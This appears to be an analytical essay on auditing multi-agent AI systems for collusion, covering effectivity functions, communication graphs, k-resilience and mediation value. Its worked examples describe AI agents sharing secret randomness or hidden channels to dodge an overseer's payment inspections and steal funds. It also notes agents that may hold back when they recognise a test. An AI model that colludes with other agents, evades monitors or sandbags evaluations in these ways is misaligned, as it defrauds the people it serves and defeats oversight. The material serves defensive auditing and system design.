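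Worst-case analysis is easier to defend here than it was for missing moves, because agents may find a way around any barrier to communication, and a bound that assumes they can talk freely would still hold. But that bound is the same with or without the barrier, so it gives a company no reason to build one. Mediated protocols address this with two guarantees. Separate cheating parties gain no new way to coordinate if the mediator is honest, and the standard guarantee against a single adversary holds even if the mediator is dishonest. An auditor can likewise report how safe a system is while the agents are isolated and what outcomes they could force if the isolation failed.

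### When every system gets a warning

N-maximality means that all the players together can force any possible outcome. So if an auditor asks only whether some coalition could pay a fake supplier, the answer is yes for every system that can pay suppliers, unless the auditor assumes that some player, such as a human overseer, would never join. If a company has forty such systems and time to investigate four, this test flags all forty and doesn't help the company choose which to investigate.

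The effectivity function contains more detail than this yes-or-no answer. The table shows four rules for a system with 20 agents, which can form 1,048,576 coalitions.

| Signatures needed | Smallest coalition that can pay | Coalitions that can pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 agent | 1,048,575 |
| 3 | 3 agents | 1,048,365 |
| 11 | 11 agents | 431,910 |
| 20 | 20 agents | 1 |

Reporting the smallest dangerous coalition therefore distinguishes systems only by their rules. Suppose one system has 20 copies of a model that share a message board, and another has 20 agents from rival companies that have never exchanged a message. If both systems require three signatures, the auditor finds 1,140 groups of three in each.

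A large coalition can also be more dangerous than a small one. Five copies of one agent with a common aim may be more likely to act together than two agents whose owners compete. If the company works through the coalitions from smallest to largest, it will reach the five copies late.

The lasting bound is useful here because the list of 1,140 groups stays valid when the company changes its models. But it doesn't show which groups to examine first. To rank them, the auditor needs current evidence about channels, shared training and past behaviour, and must update the ranking as that evidence changes. If the auditor wrongly ranks a group near the bottom, they will examine it later but won't have ruled it out.

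### Attackers that almost always succeed

Suppose a company has 100 payment channels and the overseer can inspect one a day. Two agents use a shared secret number to pick the same channel at random, so they avoid inspection on 99 days out of 100. They are still not effective for an uninspected transfer, because the overseer might inspect the channel they pick. The yes-or-no effectivity function therefore gives the same result as with two channels.

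*What Agents Can Probably Enforce* describes the usual logic of group ability as "all-or-nothing", because a group counts as able to do something only if it succeeds against the worst possible response. Bulling and Jamroga consider this appropriate for life-critical systems, security protocols and expensive projects such as space missions. Demanding certainty is cautious there because people rely on the group to succeed. When the group is attacking, the same demand understates the threat, because a thief who succeeds 99% of the time is dangerous but doesn't count as able to steal.

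The gap between certainty and high probability can be as small as one likes. *A survey of stochastic omega regular games* distinguishes three kinds of winning, which differ when players move at the same time:

- Sure winning means that a strategy wins whatever the opponent does.
- Almost-sure winning means that a strategy wins with probability 1.
- Limit-sure winning means that the player can get as close to probability 1 as it likes, even if no strategy reaches it.

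If agents face two channels, share a fresh secret coin toss each day and can keep trying without consequences, their chance of making at least one uninspected transfer approaches 1 as they continue. They are therefore almost sure to win, but not certain to, since the overseer could happen to inspect the right channel every time.

As an example of limit-sure winning, suppose an overseer can freeze payments on only one day. Each day, an agent decides whether to submit a fake invoice while the overseer decides whether to use the freeze. If the agent submits during the freeze, the company catches and removes it. If the agent waits that day, it can submit safely from then on. An agent that submits with probability 1% each day until the freeze is over fails at most 1% of the time, because it fails only if it submits on the day of the freeze. It can reduce this risk by lowering the daily probability,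 though it will then usually wait longer. It can't eliminate the risk, because the overseer might use the freeze on any day when the agent might submit.

In some models, an auditor can check for such attacks with fairly little computation. *Concurrent reachability games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) studies games in which one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it. When the game has finitely many states, the paper gives efficient methods for finding the states from which each kind of winning is possible. These methods treat the attackers as a single player, so they still assume perfect coordination.

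Worst-case analysis does not require certainty, so it can still be defended against this objection if the auditor reports the highest probability of success that perfectly coordinated attackers could guarantee. That probability is 50% with two channels and 99% with a hundred. It does not depend on the agents' actual skill at coordinating, so it stays valid for as long as the yes-or-no bound does. However, it can be hard to calculate. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a logic that can express the claim that a coalition can enforce a result with at least a given probability. If the agents see only part of what happens and have unlimited memory, no algorithm can decide every such claim.

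## Measures of group power that allow for limited coordination

An auditor who assumes perfect coordination gets the same result for twenty agents that share a message board as for twenty that have never exchanged a message. Game theorists and logicians have proposed other measures, some of which distinguish between such groups. Each of these measures allows for the failure of one or more of the five conditions, but none allows for the failure of all five.

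### Who can talk to whom

In 1977, the economist Roger Myerson proposed drawing the players as points and linking those that can communicate. A coalition can act as one only if chains of links within it connect all its members. Otherwise it splits into pieces, and its power is what the pieces can achieve independently.

When applied to effectivity functions, this takes power away from groups whose members cannot talk to each other. Under majority vote, agents 1 and 2 are effective for {pay}. But if no link connects them, each counts as a separate group, and neither can force anything.

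In the system with 20 agents and a three-signature rule, 1,140 groups of three could release money. If every message has to pass through one coordinating agent, only 171 are connected, and all of them include the coordinator. If the agents form a chain in which each talks only to its neighbours, 18 are connected. A company can usually find these links in its configuration files.

The graph also shows the power of go-betweens. In an example from *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*, two players can produce something worth 1 together but can reach each other only through a sales agent. Myerson's method gives each player the average of what they add across all the orders in which the group could assemble. Nothing is produced until all three are present, so the last to arrive adds the whole worth. Each player is last in a third of the orders and gets 1/3. If the two producers could talk directly,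 the sales agent would get nothing. Similarly, a scheduling assistant with no authority over payments does not change the effectivity function, but it may be the only way two purchasing agents can make a plan, which makes it a good place for a monitor.

The graph covers agreement, information and shared randomness only as far as they depend on a channel, and it treats connected agents as perfectly coordinated. It can also underestimate a group's power, so a missing link doesn't prove that a group is harmless. Agents 1 and 2 can win the vote without a link if each votes to pay, and copies of a model may make the same choice by default.

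Agents may also choose their own links. In *An Incomplete Cooperation Structure for a Voting Game Can Be Strategically Stable*, Feinberg constructs a voting game in which some players refuse to communicate and nobody gains by adding a link. An auditor who finds no messages between two agents should therefore check whether the system prevents them from communicating or they simply had no reason to.

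### Free talk without binding promises

Lee, Abate and Wooldridge (2025), in *Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions*, divide the players into groups that talk freely among themselves but not with outsiders. Nothing binds them to what they agree. Lee and colleagues assume that a group will settle on a joint action that passes three tests:

- All members expect the same cost.
- No member gains by switching alone.
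- No alternative helps some members without hurting others.

One application is to players choosing among identical resources, such as servers that slow down as more agents use them. Suppose three agents share two servers. If all three can talk, no agreement passes the tests. When two agents share a server and the third has its own, the two would each prefer the third agent's place. When all three share one server, each wants to leave. If only agents 1 and 2 can talk, they agree to use different servers and agent 3 picks either, so the split is always two and one. If nobody can talk and each agent picks at random, all three choose the same server a quarter of the time.

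Letting more agents talk can therefore make results worse in this model, whereas giving a coalition more strategies never shrinks its effectivity function. Lee and colleagues prove that agreements of this kind always spread players as evenly as possible across the resources if every group's size is a multiple of the number of resources, except that one group may be smaller than that number.

A group can also benefit from keeping its agreement secret from outsiders. In a three-player game that Lee and colleagues take from Aumann, each player earns 1 if nobody can talk. But if players 1 and 2 privately choose between two joint actions, player 3 considers both equally likely and responds in a way that earns everybody 2.

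This model limits each group's agreements and information to what its members can discuss. Instead of assuming enforcement, it tests whether any member would gain by switching. But the deadlock among three agents arises because the model requires their costs to be equal. Agents that would accept a coin toss or let one of them decide would avoid the deadlock, so an auditor shouldn't rely on envy to keep language models from agreeing.

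### Agreements that members would accept

In the prisoners' dilemma, according to the effectivity function, the two prisoners together can bring about the outcome in which one keeps quiet and the other gives evidence. Turrini (2011), in *Strategic Reasoning in Interdependence*, finds it hard to believe that the quiet prisoner would accept this, since he would get a long sentence while the other went free. Turrini argues that coalitions form because of what their members can do for each other.

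Turrini, Grossi and colleagues (2013), in *Forbidding undesirable agreements*, read the formula [C]φ as meaning that the members of C can bind themselves to an agreement that brings φ about. An agreement is an exchange of favours in which each member makes the choice that is best for some member of the group, and each member has one such choice made for them. For example, agent 1 can help agent 2, who helps agent 3, who helps agent 1.

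One example is based on Patricia Highsmith's novel *Strangers on a Train*, in which Guy wants to be rid of his wife and Bruno wants his father dead. If both do nothing, each gets a payoff of 2. If each kills the other's relative, nobody suspects them and each gets 8. If only one kills, the killer gets 1 and the other gets 9. Each does better by doing nothing, whatever the other does. But killing the other's relative is the best thing each can do for the other, so swapping murders counts as an agreement. A plan in which only Guy kills is not an agreement, because he gets nothing in return.

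An auditor can use this logic to shorten the list of joint strategies. Turrini and colleagues also let a designer mark some outcomes as violations, such as a cartel's high prices, and work out which agreements the rules need to forbid. The logic models whether agents are willing to make an agreement, but assumes that the agreement will be enforced. It also leaves out one-sided help, such as when some agents on OpenAI's message board volunteered for risky experiments that they expected to benefit only the others.

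### Degrees of power

Graded effectivity measures a coalition's power by the highest score it can guarantee, rather than by a yes or no. Kroupa and Teheux give an example in *Reasoning About Coalitional Effectivity in Modal Extension of Łukasiewicz Logic*, where each EU country chooses an economic policy and an outcome lists every country's employment rate. If the score is the lowest rate among a coalition's members, the measure is the highest rate the coalition can guarantee for all of them. If the score is the average rate across the EU, the measure is the highest average the coalition can guarantee.

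For an audit, the score could be the amount of money stolen. This score alone accounts for none of the five conditions, because the coalition still chooses from all its joint strategies. But the auditor can calculate it twice, once with all joint strategies and once with only the workable ones. The difference is how much less the group can steal because of poor coordination.

### Withstanding k colluders and t faults

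A designer can also build a system to withstand any coalition up to a certain size. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, call a combination of strategies σ k-resilient if, for every coalition C of at most k players, every joint strategy τ of C, and every member i of C,

u_i(σ) ≥ u_i(τ, the others' part of σ)

No member of the coalition may gain when the coalition deviates. This condition is stricter than coalition-proofness, and it covers a group in which one agent has hijacked the others or can pay them to go along. Adding t-immunity, which protects all other players from up to t players who behave unpredictably, gives (k, t)-robustness.

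In one of their protocols, five agents each hold one share of a password and need all five to recover it. Each wants to learn the password and prefers that the others don't. If the agents simply sent each other their shares, one could withhold its own and be the only one to learn the password. To prevent this, a trusted mediator collects the shares and runs a series of rounds. In each round, it sends out fresh shares that encode the real password with probability α and a dummy otherwise. The agents find out which only after exchanging these shares, and if anyone withholds one, the protocol stops for good.

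Suppose an agent gets 1 if everybody learns the password, 0 if nobody does, and 4 if only its own coalition does. Withholding yields the 4 only if the round turns out to be real, which has probability α, so the agent gets 4α on average, compared with 1 for taking part honestly. If α is at most 1/4, the agent gains nothing by withholding. At 1/4, the protocol takes four rounds on average. The calculation is the same for a coalition of four as for a single agent, so it doesn't matter how well the four coordinate. Abraham and colleagues then show how the agents can replace the mediator with messages among themselves.

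*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* notes that many games have no (k, t)-robust equilibrium. *Gamu Blue* describes the guarantee as covering any single coalition of up to k players, so it does not cover two coalitions that deviate at the same time. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) relaxes immunity by allowing the other players to lose up to some amount r. For example, a company might accept a system in which any two faulty agents cost the rest at most £500.

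This approach assumes that groups of up to k colluders meet all five conditions, and it ignores larger groups. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (2021) describes the k players as able to "all coordinate actions". Abraham and colleagues justify the cap on the grounds that large coalitions are difficult to form and coordinate. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined a single attack in July 2026, so a designer needs a better reason than that difficulty to choose a small k.

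### Reporting power as a range

*On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2012) uses a version of a game by Aumann to show how to calculate what each form of coordination is worth to the same players. The table gives player A's payoff first.

| | B chooses left | B chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses up | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses down | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

If each player tosses a coin, neither gains by changing strategy alone, and their payoffs add up to 5 on average. If they can agree on "up, left" or "down, right", the total is 6. A trusted adviser can raise the total further by picking one of the three combinations with non-zero payoffs at random and telling each player only its own move. Following this advice is in both players' interest, and the total averages 20/3, or about 6.7. The advice has to be private, because if A knew that the adviser had picked "down,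 left", A would switch to "up" and earn 5 instead of 4. With a binding agreement, they can choose "down, left" every time, for a total of 8.

The private signal therefore multiplies the best total by 10/9, and enforcement multiplies it by a further 6/5. Ashlagi and colleagues call these ratios the mediation value and the enforcement value. They prove that the mediation value never exceeds 4/3 in games with two players and two strategies each, but has no upper limit in slightly larger games. The enforcement value has no upper limit even in the two-player, two-strategy games.

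Whether mediation or enforcement matters more depends on the type of game. *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (2013) reports that when players share resources such as roads, where delays grow in proportion to use, the mediation value is at most 1.015, while the enforcement value can reach at least 1.577. A trusted adviser would therefore help these players very little, but a contract might help them a great deal.

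An auditor can do the same calculation for attackers. Suppose an overseer inspects one of two payment channels each day, and agents 1 and 2 can steal money only if they both use the uninspected one. They can make a small transfer of £1,000, which the system splits equally between them, or a large one of £4,000, all of which goes to agent 1. Each agent cares only about its own money, and they will work together for just one day. The overseer reads open messages and blocks any it can't understand, but it can't read messages sent through a secret channel. The table gives the average amount the agents can steal together if the overseer knows their plan but not their coin tosses.

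| | No binding agreement | Binding agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Open talk only | £250 | £1,000 |
| Secret channel | £500 | £2,000 |

When the agents talk openly, they can agree to attempt a transfer, but they can't name a payment channel without revealing to the overseer where to look. Each agent therefore has to choose a channel by its own coin toss, and a transfer gets through a quarter of the time. If they can communicate secretly, they can share one coin toss, and a transfer gets through half the time. Agent 2 still won't help with the large transfer unless something forces agent 1 to hand over half.

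The auditor could report that the pair can steal between £250 and £2,000 a day, depending on whether anything enforces their promises and whether they have a shared secret. They can steal at most £500 without enforcement, and at most £1,000 without a shared secret. The yes-or-no effectivity function is the same in all four cases. The £2,000 figure is their graded effectivity, with random strategies allowed.

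### Placing a real group in the range

The most direct test is to run the same agents on the same task with and without a communication channel. *Colosseum* did this with 19 models and found that the channel increased talk of collusion more clearly than it increased the colluders' gains.

The auditor needs about 60 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 25% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 25% to 30% takes about 1,250 in each. So a small number of runs can reveal a large effect but can't rule out a modest one.

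The auditor can vary other conditions in the same way. The auditor can tell the agents to collude to measure their ability, then leave out the instruction to measure their willingness. To test enforcement, the auditor can give two agents an automatic account that holds their deposits until both have kept their promise. Replacing the partners' messages with messages from unrelated runs would show whether the agents gain from what their partners tell them or only from writing out their own plans.

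A run without a channel can also reveal a hidden one. If the auditor plays the role of overseer and knows how often each agent uses each payment channel, agents that choose independently can get through at most a quarter of the time. Agents that get through much more often must share a signal that the auditor hasn't found.

The length of the conversation also matters. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* gives an example in which player 1 knows a secret bit. Players 3 and 4 can each pass and earn 1, or guess the bit and win 5 if they are right or lose 5 if they are wrong. Players 1 and 2 earn whatever player 3 earns in some cases and whatever player 4 earns in others, and only player 2 knows which case they are in. If the players can't talk, no three of them can all do better than they do when everybody passes. With one round of messages, player 1 can tell player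 3 the bit, and players 1, 2 and 3 all gain on average.

In a second version, players 1 and 2 lose 5 if player 3 guesses when their payoff depends on player 4. Player 3 would use the bit either way, so player 1 has to hear from player 2 before deciding whether to tell player 3. The scheme therefore needs two rounds of messages, and an auditor who allowed only one would wrongly conclude that talking made no difference.

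Unlike the calculated top of the range, these measurements go out of date when the model changes, and they may be too low if agents recognise the test and hold back.

### Whether these measures bring goals back in

Effectivity functions are appealing because an auditor can use them without knowing what the agents want. Critics can object that most measures that allow for limited coordination lack this advantage. The objection applies to some of these measures much more than to others.

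| Measure | What the auditor must know besides the game form | Does it depend on the agents' goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Communication graph | Who can message whom | No |
| Communication partition | The groups and each agent's costs | Yes |
| Logic of agreement | Each agent's preferences | Yes |
| Graded effectivity | The auditor's own score for each outcome | No |
| Resilience to k colluders | Each agent's payoffs and a limit on collusion | Yes |
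| Immunity to t faults | A limit on faults and what counts as harm | Not on those of the faulty agents |

Turrini's argument is a partial answer. An effectivity function leaves out goals by counting plans that a group's members would never accept as within the group's power. This amounts to assuming that goals never prevent a joint plan, which is a strong assumption. It is reasonable for attackers, but for defenders it leaves out a reason they might fail.

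Designers can sometimes use more agents instead of relying on the agents' goals. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* compares how many agents are needed to replace a trusted mediator with private messages when up to k agents collude and up to t others behave unpredictably. If the number of agents n is greater than 3k + 3t, the designer doesn't need to know what any of them want. If the designer knows their goals and the agents can punish those who deviate, n greater than 2k + 3t is enough. With two colluders and one unpredictable agent, the first condition requires at least ten agents and the second at least eight.

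The objection is most serious when an auditor presents a figure that depends on the agents' goals as a limit on harm. In the payment example, preventing binding agreements is the better remedy if agent 2 helps only when paid, since it cuts the possible theft from £2,000 to £500 a day, while closing the secret channel cuts it only to £1,000. But if an outsider has planted an instruction that makes agent 2 help without being paid, the pair can make the large transfer without any agreement about the money, so preventing such agreements achieves nothing. Closing the secret channel still halves the theft, whatever the agents want.
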